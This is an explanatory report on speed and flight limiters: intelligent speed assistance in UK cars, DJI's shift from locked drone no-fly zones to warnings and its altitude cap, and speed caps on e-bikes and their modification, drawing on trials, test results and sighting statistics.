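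The confusion is understandable because many new British cars have ISA anyway. Building a separate version for Britain costs money, so manufacturers usually sell the version that meets the stricter EU rules, according to Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations*.

The law will probably require intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in new vehicles. In July 2026 the Department for Transport announced that it would mandate ISA and 17 other safety technologies in mass-produced vehicles. Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026) reports that the department still had to draft the legislation, and that new types of vehicle will have to comply 12 months after it takes effect. Drivers will still be able to override ISA or turn it off for a journey.

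### How many lives could ISA save?

ISA has not been compulsory long enough for anyone to compare crash records from countries where most cars have it with records from countries where most don't. Researchers instead measure how ISA changes drivers' speeds and use those changes to estimate its effect on crashes.

Peiris and colleagues describe one such trial in the Australian state of New South Wales in 2009 and 2010. Researchers fitted 104 light vehicles with a version of ISA that only gave warnings. They recorded each vehicle's speed for at least a month without it, for three months with it, and again afterwards. The devices logged position and speed every ten seconds, producing 7.5 million records. The trial area had about 2,500 km of road, 932 speed zones and more than 4,000 speed signs.

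To turn speeds into crashes, the researchers used curves that show how the risk of a crash rises with speed. For one speed zone, the calculation can be written as:

**Reduction in crash risk = 1 − Σ p₁(v)·R(v) / Σ p₀(v)·R(v)**

Here *p₀(v)* is the share of driving at speed *v* without ISA, *p₁(v)* is the share with ISA, and *R(v)* is the relative risk of a crash at that speed. The researchers then applied the reduction in each zone to the number of serious crashes there. They estimated that deaths in New South Wales would fall by 8.4% and serious injuries by 5.9% if every vehicle had ISA.

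Because *R* rises steeply with speed, the result depends heavily on the fastest drivers. In a 60 km/h zone, the estimate changes far more when ISA slows a driver from 85 to 60 than when it slows one from 65 to 60. But someone driving at 85 there is usually doing so on purpose and seems the least likely to respond to a beep. The projection for the whole state therefore assumes that its fastest drivers would respond as those in the trial did.

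A simpler method estimates the effect on accidents from the change in average speed. Unger and Schubert report that ISA reduced average speeds by 2 to 7 km/h in trials. They mention a rule of thumb that each 1 km/h reduction prevents 3% of accidents, which would mean roughly 6% to 20% fewer accidents. However, the rule dates from 1984, when cars and roads were quite different.

Unger and Schubert doubted the forecasts behind the EU's decision to require ISA. One gave a range of 24 to 249 deaths prevented over five years. A cost-benefit analysis had assumed that by 2010 all new cars would have satellite navigation and speed-limit maps would cover all of Europe. But only 60% of new German cars had satellite navigation in 2017, and the maps still didn't cover all of Europe in 2018. The analysis also left out the cost to society of making and updating the maps. The motoring clubs that commissioned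 the review had an interest in the outcome, but these criticisms are easy to check and seem fair.

Part of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many crashes speeding causes. Police across Europe attribute only about 3% of injury accidents to excessive speed. As Unger and Schubert note, police officers don't usually reconstruct crashes, so they can't say exactly how fast a vehicle was travelling. When engineers reconstructed 10,742 German crashes, they found that speed had contributed to 15.2% of all injury crashes and 24.2% of fatal ones, according to Peiris and colleagues. An estimate of ISA's benefits based on the police figure would be far too low.

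### How often ISA gets the limit wrong

In June 2026 Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles for insurers, published results for three cars with ISA. Its engineers drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 for a total of just over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. They measured accuracy by distance, as the EU's approval test does, and counted how often the system was correct when the limit changed, allowing delays of up to two seconds.

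| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars exceeded the EU's overall requirement to show the correct speed limit for 90% of the distance driven. But the MG showed the wrong limit after about one in four changes in the speed limit, and even the BMW did so after about one in ten.

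The two measures differ because they give different weight to long and short stretches of road. A drive might have 90 miles of motorway at a single limit, followed by ten one-mile stretches through towns, each with a different limit. A system that gets two of the town limits wrong is still correct for 98 of the 100 miles. But the limit changes 11 times, counting the start of the motorway, and the system gets only nine of those limits right, or 82%. These figures are close to the Tesla's.

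More generally, if each error begins at a change of limit, then:

**Share of distance wrong = share of changes wrong × (average length of a wrong stretch ÷ average distance between changes)**

The MG's wrong readings lasted about a third as long as the average stretch between changes, since 8.7% is about a third of 25.7%. The BMW's lasted about a sixth as long. The errors were short either because they fell on short stretches of road or because the system corrected itself before the next change.

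Thatcham's measure is more relevant to safety. Drivers who have been on a motorway for an hour already know the limit. They need the most help when they enter a village where it falls from 60 to 30 mph, but the EU's measure gives that village very little weight. Both measures also allow a delay, which is a small example of the gap between check and use. The delay matters because a car at 60 mph covers more than 50 metres in two seconds.

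Neither measure accounts for the size of an error. The BMW made the fewest errors, but they were much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph.

An absurd reading of 100 mph is mostly harmless if ISA only displays it. It becomes dangerous when the car uses the reading to set its adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Thatcham warned that the car may then brake or accelerate sharply and unexpectedly. A false reading of 10 mph on a motorway could lead to a collision from behind. A system therefore needs to identify the limit more accurately when it has more control over the car.

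Awan reports that Thatcham's engineer Yousif Al-Ani suggested filtering out any reading that isn't a legal limit in the country. This would take little effort and would remove the most absurd errors, but it would not help when the car displays 40 mph on a 30 mph street, because both are real limits.

ISA's speed-limit lookup is least reliable in the conditions where many speeding crashes happen. Unger and Schubert put its average error rate at about 10% in dry, normal conditions and assumed 15–25% in rain or at night. Of the speeding crashes they examined, 52% happened on wet or otherwise slippery roads and 42% at twilight or night.

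Safety ratings may push manufacturers to improve. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), a draft of its new test procedure, awards separate points for accuracy by distance and accuracy at changes in the speed limit, with a threshold of 80% for each. On Thatcham's figures, the Tesla and the BMW would earn both sets of points and the MG only one. Al-Ani told Auto Express that the minimum at changes should probably be 90%, which the BMW would barely reach.

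### Roads without signs

Thatcham's cars made mistakes on roads where the limit was usually available from a sign or a map. Peiris and colleagues studied rural Australia, where it often isn't. Much of the region has no mobile signal, so a car can't download map updates and has to rely on its camera, but many roads there have few speed signs or none.

Peiris and colleagues at Monash University estimated how many deaths and serious injuries ISA warnings could prevent in Victoria, South Australia and Queensland if every vehicle had ISA. They then checked a few random locations on each type of road in Victoria for speed signs. If at least half had no sign nearby, they treated all roads of that type as having no signs, and they made similar assumptions for the other two states. Finally, they subtracted the deaths and injuries on those roads from the total that ISA could prevent.

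Missing signs eliminated 27–34% of the expected benefit, so 11–15 fewer deaths and 74–179 fewer serious injuries would be prevented each year across the three states. The range comes mainly from different assumptions about how many crashes involved speeding.

The method is crude and may exaggerate the loss in cities. Peiris and colleagues assumed that local streets in major cities had no signs, so ISA would not work there, although digital maps are widely available in urban areas. They thought their overall figure was more likely to be too low, partly because Victoria may have more signs than the other states. In both cases, much of the loss is on minor roads, where a fixed cap would not help either.

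### Do drivers switch it off?

The safety estimates also assume that drivers leave ISA on. Al-Ani told Auto Express that people turn the system off because it isn't good enough, and Thatcham's chief executive said the same. These are expert opinions, as Thatcham tested the accuracy of three cars but didn't measure how often owners turn ISA off. *Influencing the uptake of in-vehicle safety technologies and quantifying impacts*, from National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways and major roads, found more generally that some drivers disable systems they consider intrusive and that actual use often differs from what forecasts assume.

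The British road-safety charity Brake reports in *Transport Secretary urged to act on vehicle safety* that 67% of more than 2,000 drivers favoured making ISA compulsory in new vehicles. But drivers can support the policy and still switch the system off after repeated false warnings, so surveys of public support don't show whether they will leave it on. The reports on switching off and overriding that the European Commission requires from manufacturers should provide better evidence.

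Who switches ISA off matters as much as how many do. Suppose the New South Wales estimate is right that warnings would cut deaths by 8.4% if everyone used them. If 40% of drivers turned the system off and they were typical drivers, the reduction would be about 5%. But if that 40% included most of the habitual speeders and accounted for four-fifths of the deaths that ISA could prevent, the reduction would be only 1.7%.

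Lorry fleets avoid much of the problem of drivers switching off their limiters, because the employer sets the cap and the driver cannot turn it off. The employer also benefits from the lower fuel bill. A fixed cap cannot misread the speed limit, which removes one common reason for wanting to turn it off. In a private car, the driver who most needs intelligent speed assistance (ISA) decides every day whether to use it. Owner-operators of lorries also control their own limiters, which may be one reason why a voluntary cap suits large firms better than small ones.

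### Limiters for convicted speeders

One response is to take the choice away from drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. Virginia has passed a law that lets judges order some convicted speeders to use an ISA device that holds the car to the local limit, and Washington State has passed a similar law. British campaigners want a comparable measure for repeat offenders. *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that the authorities caught more than 270,000 people in a year driving faster than 40 mph in 30 mph zones.

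Such a restriction depends on both the road's speed limit and the driver's record. It concentrates the inconvenience of ISA on the people most likely to cause harm and leaves other drivers free to override the system. But false readings matter more, because a driver who can't switch the device off has to put up with every error. The authorities also need a way to link the driver to the car, because the court order applies to a person and the limiter is installed in a vehicle.

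Restrictions of this kind depend heavily on institutions, as alcohol interlocks show. These breath-testing devices stop a car from starting if the driver has drunk too much. The Department for Transport considered requiring new cars to be easy to fit with interlocks, but noted that this would reduce casualties only if there were a programme for using them, for example through court orders. Great Britain has no such programme, and Road Safety GB reports that the government left the requirement out of its plans for that reason. Court-ordered speed limiters would likewise need judges with the power to impose them, approved installers and someone to check that the devices stay in place.

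## Why did the largest drone maker build in no-fly zones and then remove them?

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of small drones, introduced no-fly zones in 2013, when few countries had detailed rules for drones. From 2024 it turned the zones into warnings, arguing that regulators now had better tools and that the zones delayed legitimate flights. The change is like replacing intelligent speed assistance (ISA) that controls the car's speed with a version that only beeps. Researchers predicted that more drones would enter restricted airspace, but the evidence is still too weak to show whether they were right.

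### How the zones worked

The zones relied on geofencing, in which a drone finds its position by satellite and compares it with a stored map of boundaries (Leswing, 2015, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*).

The restrictions varied by zone. In a warning zone, the pilot saw an alert in the app and could carry on. In some more sensitive zones, the drone stopped at the boundary, but pilots could authorise themselves if they had verified their DJI account with a phone number and a credit card. In the most restrictive zones, such as those around major runways, the drone would not take off or enter until DJI unlocked it. The pilot had to send DJI proof of the regulator's permission and wait for someone to review it.

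Self-authorisation let a pilot override a no-fly restriction by confirming the decision from an account that DJI could trace. It wouldn't stop a determined pilot, but it left a record. An airline could use it, for example, to inspect its own parked aircraft with a drone at an airport.

In November 2015 DJI added temporary restrictions, such as those over forest fires and sports stadiums, using data from a startup called AirMap. A drone could apply these only if it had downloaded them in time, and the notice given could be short. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reproduces an example from July 2024. At 9:26 one morning, the FAA announced restrictions over Indianapolis for a VIP's visit, starting at 11:15. The announcement corrected the times in an earlier one, so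 a drone that had last updated its map before then would have had either the wrong times or no restriction at all.

The researchers' sensors detected two DJI drones flying inside one of the restricted areas that day. The researchers suspected that the police were operating one of them, but the other was badly placed for police work. Nobody knows whether its map was out of date, but a drone with an outdated map would not have been blocked from flying there.

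Permanent zones had errors too, because DJI originally drew them as circles. Aircraft fly low mainly along the line of the runway, so a circle can cover land beside the runway that needs little protection and leave out part of the approach. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, found that the zones over-protected some areas and under-protected others. In 2018 DJI responded by adding bow-tie-shaped zones, which follow the approaches more closely. It had to ask customers to update their software to get the new zones.

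### Why DJI restricted its own drones

No regulator required DJI to do any of this. DJI says it introduced the zones to keep pilots from accidentally flying near airports, prisons and government buildings while aviation authorities worked out their own rules.

DJI also had a commercial reason to act. In August 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security issued an alert after drones flew close to airliners at New York's JFK airport three days in a row. Senator Chuck Schumer then introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in the United States, but it had stalled by the time DJI announced its upgrade in November. Kevin Pomfret, a lawyer who works on drones, told Leswing that the industry was responding to calls for action and perhaps hoping to "hold off on draconian legislation".

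By 2025 this pressure had largely gone. Regulators had chosen other tools, and DJI was maintaining a restriction that annoyed some customers and that competitors didn't have to match.

### From locked zones to warnings

DJI made the change region by region.

| Date | Where DJI made the change |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | The UK, Switzerland and eight EU countries, including France and Germany |
| June 2024 | Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg |
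| January 2025 | The United States (from 13 January) and the remaining EU countries |
| November 2025 | All remaining markets |

DJI (2024), the first announcement, tied the European change to a new EU rule requiring manufacturers to let users download and display official maps of drone zones. Displaying a zone is a much weaker requirement than enforcing it, and the operator has to make sure the map is current. In the United States, DJI (2025) replaced its own map with FAA data and turned its "Restricted Zones" into "Enhanced Warning Zones", where the pilot sees an alert but can keep flying. In November 2025, DJI (2025) extended the change to the rest of the world and said it would finish by closing the unlock service in early 2026.

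American owners had to connect the app to the internet and accept the update, so the restrictions presumably disappeared gradually. If DJI closed the unlock service as planned, anyone who never updated could be left with locked zones and no way to request access.

### Were DJI's reasons good ones?

Three days after the US change, DJI published a defence of it. Its most persuasive argument was that the old restrictions delayed authorized flights. The FAA's automated Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) can approve flights near many airports instantly, but a pilot with that approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review. DJI said this was especially hard on public safety agencies, for whom delays in lifesaving work are "simply unacceptable". Preventing a search team from launching its drone is a serious false positive, and even a few such cases could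 outweigh a lot of minor inconvenience to hobbyists.

DJI also said that its map didn't always match FAA data. It had drawn the zones around airports from an international standard, so its software could block a flight that was legal according to the FAA's map.

These are real problems, but DJI could have fixed both without abandoning enforcement. It could have loaded the FAA's map and kept the zones locked. It might also have fixed the delay by connecting its zones to the FAA's approval system so that authorised pilots automatically received an unlock code, as researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida had proposed in 2018.

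Automatic unlocking would not have worked for everyone, because some operators, including universities, fly under permissions that LAANC doesn't record. Wallace and colleagues found no matching LAANC approval for 47% of the flights they detected near Daytona Beach airport and 68% of those near Terre Haute, Indiana. Some of these pilots probably had another form of permission and others had none, so DJI would still have needed a person to tell them apart.

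The FAA's map isn't perfect either. Wallace and colleagues found that it doesn't seem to account for heliports. At one hospital in Daytona Beach, a pilot could get automatic approval to fly a drone up to 100 feet above the main helicopter pad.

DJI also pointed out that aviation regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in more than a decade. It added that its system had "always been an educational" tool and not a means of enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with its 2015 statement that drones would by default not enter or take off in sensitive locations, because blocking takeoff is a form of enforcement.

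### Can Remote ID replace the zones?

DJI also pointed to Remote ID, a US requirement for drones to broadcast their identity and location, much like a car's number plate. In Cheng's terms, relying on Remote ID instead of built-in no-fly zones replaces structure with fiat, because the drone can enter the zone and the authorities try to find and punish the pilot afterwards.

Remote ID helps police find a pilot only if the drone has it and someone nearby is receiving the signal. By April 2025, about half of US registrations for commercial and other non-recreational drones had Remote ID, as did 31% of recreational registrations, according to figures the FAA gave to Wallace and colleagues. A receiver has a range of about ten miles at most, and no national network connects the receivers. At least 38% of the flights in the study lasted less than five minutes, which is rarely long enough for a police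 officer to reach the pilot.

Enforcement can work where the authorities assign enough people to it, though few places could spare that many officers on an ordinary day. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a team from the FBI and the sheriff's department used a detection system that could locate a drone's operator. The team made 49 detections and intercepts in one day, according to *Busy airspace*, an article for the US Forest Service (Avitt, 2026).

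### Was the timing political?

Moore reports in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that some people suspected DJI of retaliating against the US government. Ten days before the change, the Department of Commerce had published a notice that prepared the way for a ban on DJI drones.

DJI denied this and said it had planned to make the US change months earlier but had delayed it for technical reasons. The European rollout supports DJI's account, because it began a year before the Commerce Department's notice. But it doesn't explain why DJI chose that week, which only the company's internal records could show.

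The restriction also depended heavily on one company. DJI made 86% of the drones that Wallace and colleagues detected, though that may overstate its market share because it adopted Remote ID early. It could remove the restriction from most of the consumer drones in the country with a single policy change. An AI developer that adds a restriction voluntarily can withdraw it just as easily.

### Did the zones keep drones away?

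The best direct evidence comes from Embry-Riddle researchers, who mounted a radio sensor on a building near Daytona Beach International Airport in May 2018. Over 13 days they detected 192 flights by 73 DJI drones, according to AVweb's *ERAU Study Finds Drone Collision Risks Near Airports*. They found far fewer flights where DJI's software restricted flying. Zones that only gave a warning, or that the pilot could easily override, seemed to deter very little.

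If that is right, DJI removed most of the locked zones' effect when it turned them into warnings. But the study was observational, and the most restrictive zones were also the closest to the runways, where a sensible pilot would hesitate to fly anyway, so some of the difference may not be due to the software. The sample was also small, and the sensor detected only DJI drones.

The zones didn't keep everyone out. The researchers detected several drones within one nautical mile of the airport. DJI's software may have prevented two of them from flying, but the team could not explain how others had flown in a zone that required DJI's approval. The pilots may have had permission or circumvented the restriction. Ryan Wallace, who led the study, told AOPA "we just don't know", so the study doesn't estimate how common circumvention was.

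Failing to keep drones away from aircraft could have serious consequences. In one case, a sensor detected a drone at 90 feet, a quarter of a nautical mile from a runway's approach path, seconds after an aircraft had come in on that approach. The aircraft had probably descended through the drone's altitude.

Wallace also led the March 2025 FAA-sponsored study, which used Remote ID receivers in Indiana and Florida. He and his colleagues predicted that removing the restrictions would probably increase incursions around airports, prisons and other protected sites. They based this on the number of DJI drones in use and on flights they had already seen over restricted places. One drone, for example, took off from a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute and flew over a federal prison and then a county jail. They acknowledged that the effect of DJI's change was unknown, because they had finished collecting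 data before DJI made it.

### What happened to sightings afterwards?

The FAA collects reports of drones near airports from pilots, the police and the public. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives the totals.

| Quarter | Reported sightings |
|---|---:|
| October to December 2019 | 382 |
| April to June 2025 | 617 |
| July to September 2025 | 532 |
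| October to December 2025 | 304 |
| January to March 2026 | 320 |
| April to June 2026 | 601 |

People fly more drones in warm weather. Wallace and colleagues detected 24 flights in December 2023 and 961 the following May, although they were also adding sensors during that period. The increase from 320 to 601 sightings, which Khan (2026) cites in *America has a drone problem. Can its defenses keep up?* as evidence of a national security crisis, may therefore be seasonal. Comparing the same quarter in different years removes most of the seasonal effect, and sightings fell slightly from 617 in spring 2025 to 601 in spring 2026.

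Both of those springs came after DJI's US change, so they can't show what sightings were like before it. They are slight evidence against a large effect that grew as more owners installed the update. A proper test would also include the same quarter in 2023 and 2024. The FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports* has a file of individual reports for each of those quarters, but its only overall figure is "more than 100" reports a month.

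In Magill's figures, sightings were about 20% lower in the last quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2019, when the zones were still locked. That doesn't fit a surge in incursions, but so much else changed in those six years that the comparison can't rule out a smaller effect from removing the zones.

By contrast, *Mehr Drohnensichtungen an deutschen Flughäfen* (2026), from the aviation site aero.de, reports 166 drone sightings at Germany's 15 international airports in the first half of 2026, up from 101 a year earlier. Germany was among the first countries where DJI removed its no-fly zones, in January 2024, so both figures come from after the removal. The increase could be a delayed effect of the removal, but it could equally be due to more drones or more vigilant pilots.

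### Why sightings are weak evidence

Many drone sightings cannot be confirmed. In June 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight reported a possible drone while approaching Newark. The FAA reviewed the case with the FBI and local police and found no evidence of an unauthorised drone. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the way into JFK, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft.

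Even a genuine sighting may not involve much danger. The Academy of Model Aeronautics reviewed 764 early FAA reports and classed only 27 of them (3.5%) as close calls, according to AVweb's *Drone-Airplane Conflicts Are Rare*. The academy represents hobbyists, so it had an interest in a low number, but the US Government Accountability Office's *Drones take flight so do concerns about safety* reports a similarly low rate. Of more than 2,000 sightings near airports since 2021, at most 60 led a pilot to take evasive action.

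Pilots also miss most drones. Wallace and colleagues cite an earlier flight test in which pilots spotted only 13.6% of the hovering drones. The number of reports therefore depends heavily on how carefully people look, and publicity about drones can raise it even if the number of drones stays the same.

General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023) describes a study that used sensor data on nearly 460,000 drone flights around Dallas-Fort Worth airport between August 2018 and July 2021, when DJI's zones were still locked. The researchers compared the drones' positions with those of piloted aircraft and found 24 cases in which the two came within 500 feet of each other, or about one in 19,000 drone flights. Repeating the study now would test the predicted increase far better than counting sightings.

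### The Palisades Fire collision

On 9 January 2025 a man launched a DJI drone from the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica, California, to look at damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a plane that drops water on fires, with two crew on board. The Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025) says the impact made a hole of about three by six inches in the left wing, and that repairs cost at least $65,169. Winton and Fry reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that the plane landed safely but was out of service for about five days.

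DJI removed its restrictions in the US four days after the collision, so the collision can't be a test of that decision, although the trade site DroneXL treats it as one.

The collision might still show that the old system failed, but only if a flight restriction covered the place where the drone hit the plane. The drone pilot's lawyers cited a geofencing failure in his defence, but the sources disagree about whether the location was restricted. Avitt says the drone was violating a temporary restriction, and Winton and Fry report that the authorities described the airspace as restricted. The Justice Department says only that the FAA had prohibited drones "near" the fires. According to Moore, the plane's path that day appears to have stayed outside the restricted areas.

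If a restriction did cover the spot, DJI's system produced a false negative, perhaps because the drone hadn't downloaded the new boundary. If Moore is right, the system may have worked as designed, and the boundary was in the wrong place. Interfering with firefighting is illegal either way, but a drone's software can only apply restrictions that have a mapped boundary.

The Forest Service counted 218 drone sightings over active wildfires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined. But 184 of those came from the Palisades Fire and the nearby Eaton Fire, which began before DJI's change and burned beside one of the country's largest cities. The authorities also stepped up detection after the collision. Without those two fires, the 2025 total is 34, still about twice the earlier average of 18 a year. That is consistent with the predicted increase, though a single bad fire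 could produce a difference that large.

These incursions do harm even without a collision. Fire managers have to ground their aircraft when someone spots an unauthorised drone, which can stop the work for up to 15 minutes.

### The limit that stayed the same everywhere

DJI's drones also have a built-in cap that, by default, stops them from climbing above 500 metres (about 1,640 feet) wherever they are. US rules generally allow only 400 feet. Wallace and colleagues recorded the maximum altitude of 6,037 flights, and their data can be used to examine the cap's effect.

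| Highest point of the flight | Flights | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 400 feet | 4,683 | 77.6% |
| 400 to 500 feet | 573 | 9.5% |
| 500 to 1,600 feet | 729 | 12.1% |
| 1,600 to 1,650 feet | 51 | 0.8% |
| Above 1,650 feet | 1 | less than 0.1% |

The cap clearly works. About ten flights peaked in each 50-foot band just below 1,600 feet, but 51 peaked in the band that contains the cap, and one went higher. Some pilots were evidently climbing until the drone stopped. Owners can defeat the cap, but hardly anyone in this sample seems to have done so. The true number may be somewhat higher, because someone who alters a drone may also stop it from broadcasting the signal the researchers relied on.

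Yet the cap does little to enforce the legal limit of 400 feet. Of the 1,354 flights that went above that limit, 96% stayed below 1,600 feet, where the cap had no effect. Like Volvo's cap of 180 km/h, the drone cap is reliable mainly because it is so far above the legal limit. The legal limit seems to have had more influence, since more than three times as many flights peaked in the 50 feet below it as in the 50 feet above it.

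DJI could lower the cap to 400 feet, but this would block some legal flights. US rules let a commercial pilot fly higher close to a tall structure, for example to inspect a tower. The researchers examined 88 flights near structures in Fishers, Indiana, and none went more than 400 feet above the top of the structure. To allow such flights but block other flights above 400 feet, the drone would have to look up where tall structures are, so the cap would depend on context.

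The cap also helps check pilots' reports. If the JetBlue pilot hit a drone at 3,000 feet, the drone was flying nearly twice as high as DJI's software normally allows. It could have been another brand or an altered DJI drone, but it seems more likely that the pilot was mistaken. Other reports are harder to judge because the FAA records the aircraft's altitude, and the drone may have been far below it.

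Even a cap of 400 feet would not prevent the most dangerous encounters, which happen where aircraft fly low. In August 2021, a light aircraft coming in to land near Toronto hit a police drone that had been hovering at 400 feet for more than two minutes. In December 2023, a drone hit a sightseeing helicopter in Daytona Beach at about 180 to 200 feet, causing about $60,000 in damage. A cap of 150 feet might have prevented both collisions, but 85% of the flights Wallace and colleagues recorded went higher. A no-fly zone could have protected the helicopter without restricting drones elsewhere, but DJI's map would have needed to include a makeshift landing area beside a flea market.

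## Who removes the speed cap from an e-bike, and what has been done about it?

Many e-bike riders would like to go faster than their bike's speed cap allows, whereas few drone pilots ever reach DJI's 500-metre altitude cap, so few have a reason to remove it. In Europe, the motor stops helping at 25 km/h, and some owners modify their bikes so that it keeps helping above that speed. In parts of the United States, the seller is often responsible, because many machines sold as e-bikes can exceed the legal limits when new. Manufacturers and governments have tried tamper detection, sales bans and roadside tests, but there is little evidence that any of these has made modified bikes less common.

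### How the cap keeps an e-bike a bicycle

In the European Union, the usual e-bike is a pedelec, whose motor helps only while the rider is pedalling. The German bicycle industry association ZIV (2025) explains that the law treats it as a bicycle if the motor has a continuous rated power of at most 250 watts and stops assisting by 25 km/h. The cap limits only the motor's help, so a rider can still go faster than 25 km/h by pedalling hard or rolling downhill.

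American limits are higher. At least 43 states use some version of a three-class system, generally with a 750-watt limit, according to *Exploring Electric Bicycle Safety Performance Data and Policy Options for California* (Agrawal and Fang, 2025).

| Class | When the motor helps | Assistance stops at |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 | Only while the rider pedals | 20 mph (32 km/h) |
| 2 | While the rider pedals or uses a hand throttle | 20 mph (32 km/h) |
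| 3 | Only while the rider pedals | 28 mph (45 km/h) |

The 750-watt power limit is ambiguous. Neither federal nor California law specifies whether it applies to a motor's peak power or to the power it can sustain, which is considerably lower.

A bike that exceeds the cap moves into another legal category. Germany allows S-pedelecs, which assist up to 45 km/h, but treats them as small motorcycles. According to *Hintergrundpapier S-Pedelecs* (2026), from the German transport association VCD, the rider needs insurance, a helmet and a moped licence, and can't tow a child trailer. Riders also generally have to use the road instead of the cycle path.

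This makes the legal obligations increase sharply at 25 km/h. A commuter who wants help up to 32 km/h, which would be normal in California, has to meet all the requirements for a moped. A modified pedelec provides the extra speed but still looks like a bike that needs no number plate. Riding it on public roads is illegal, but until someone checks the bike, the rider keeps the practical advantages of a bicycle.

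An e-bike's motor usually has more power than the speed cap lets it use. Agrawal and Fang note that most manufacturers set the limit below what the battery could deliver. The cap resembles Volvo's 180 km/h limiter in this respect.

### How many riders have a modified bike?

Bucsuházy, Vedra and colleagues (2026), in *Users of modified pedelecs*, completed 1,006 interviews with Czech e-cyclists, online and in the field. About 10% had a modified bike. Modification was more common among men, younger riders and people who rode long distances each year. Owners of modified bikes also reported less helmet use, more drinking before riding and more crashes.

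Some owners of modified bikes probably denied having one, since riding one on the road is illegal. If a third of them did, the true share would be about 15%. But the estimate could be too high if keen riders were more willing to answer questions about e-bikes.

The survey doesn't show that modification causes crashes. Someone who rides 5,000 km a year has more chances to crash than someone who rides 500 km, and a young man who drinks before riding might crash just as often with the cap in place. The sample contained only about 100 owners of modified bikes, which makes these explanations hard to separate.

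Dutch insurance figures on fatbikes, wide-tyred e-bikes that are popular with teenagers, have a similar problem. *Fatbike accidents in first nine months doubled to nearly 700* (Comiteau, 2026) reports that the legal expenses insurer DAS counted 672 accidents in the first nine months of 2026, up from 344 a year earlier. Nearly a third of the cases involved illegal or modified fatbikes. To tell whether these bikes crash more often than other fatbikes, we would need to know what share of the fatbikes on the road they make up. If they account for 30% of accidents, they crash almost four times as often as the others if their share is 10%, but no more often if it is 30%.

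In 2025, Robert Mittelstaedt, a founder of the campaign group E-Bike Access, counted the electric two-wheelers parked at 19 middle and high schools near San Francisco, with help from county staff at some of them. The observers recorded each machine's brand and model and looked up its specifications. Of the 487 machines, only 59 (12%) belonged to one of the three legal classes. Some machines had the wrong class sticker, which Mittelstaedt presumed their riders had added as a disguise.

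A campaigner did much of the counting, in places where many residents were already worried about e-bikes. The schools are unlikely to represent the country, since a market research firm estimated that 43% of the e-bikes sold in 2024 were in Class 1 alone. But the results were similar across counties. The share of machines that were legal was 12% in Marin County and 13% in San Mateo County, and at a high school in Palo Alto it was seven of 59.

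The Czech survey asked about bikes that someone had modified, whereas the Californian count included any machine that was too fast or powerful, whoever was responsible. Agrawal and Fang found sellers advertising a legal top speed alongside a higher, "unlocked" one, sometimes with a disclaimer that the faster setting was for private land. A teenager with such a bike needs no technical skill to exceed the cap.

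### What a roadside test can show

Dutch police put e-bikes on a roller bench to find the speed at which the motor stops helping. They can also ride the bike while measuring its speed with a laser. A first offence brings a fine and a warning, and the police can seize the bike after a second offence within two years.

Fines for using or parking an unapproved vehicle on the road rose from 643 in 2023 to 4,845 in 2024, then fell slightly to 4,694 in 2025, according to figures the infrastructure minister gave parliament in *Beantwoording Kamervragen uitblijven boetes en inbeslagnames fatbikes* (Karremans, 2026). The July letter *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026) reports that police had issued 1,642 fines in 2026 by the end of May. That is a pace of about 3,900 a year, although cases still with prosecutors will raise the total.

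These figures reflect policing more than tampering. The large increase came after the police started buying almost 250 mobile test benches at the end of 2023. The fines also cover other unapproved vehicles, although the police said most of the 2026 cases involved fatbikes. Working out the share of illegal bikes would require knowing how many passed the test.

The number of seizures is even less certain. DutchNews.nl's *Police confiscated 10,500 illegal fatbikes last year* (2025) reports that the public prosecution department counted at least 10,500 in 2024. But Karremans told parliament in April 2026 that no seizure figures were available, because police records have no separate category for fatbikes. The prosecutors' figure is also more than twice the number of fines that year, which is odd if police normally seize a bike only after a second offence. Cases still with prosecutors don't appear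 in the fine statistics, which may explain part of the gap.

Some bikes have both a legal setting and a faster one, and they pass the roller-bench test if they are in the legal setting at the time. Veltman (2025), a Dutch MP, said in a written question that for this reason police could not fine riders of modified fatbikes in the great majority of cases. That is a politician's account of what the police reported, not a measured rate. In a debate record published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, a speaker complained that once a bike passes the test, there is no longer any point in looking at its computer.

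This is another case where the bike can behave differently in use than it did in the test. In the motion *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid*, Van Dijk and Stoffer (2026) argued that an e-bike's construction should make assistance above 25 km/h impossible. California's vehicle code already uses similar wording, limiting Class 1 to bikes "not capable" of assisting beyond 20 mph.

A rule about capability would cover a bike with a hidden fast mode even if the police never saw anyone use it. But almost any motor could go faster if someone replaced enough of its parts, so the law would have to distinguish bikes that need only a change of setting to go faster from those that need work in a workshop. The police would also need a way to tell the two kinds of bike apart at the roadside.

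### Making the cap harder to remove

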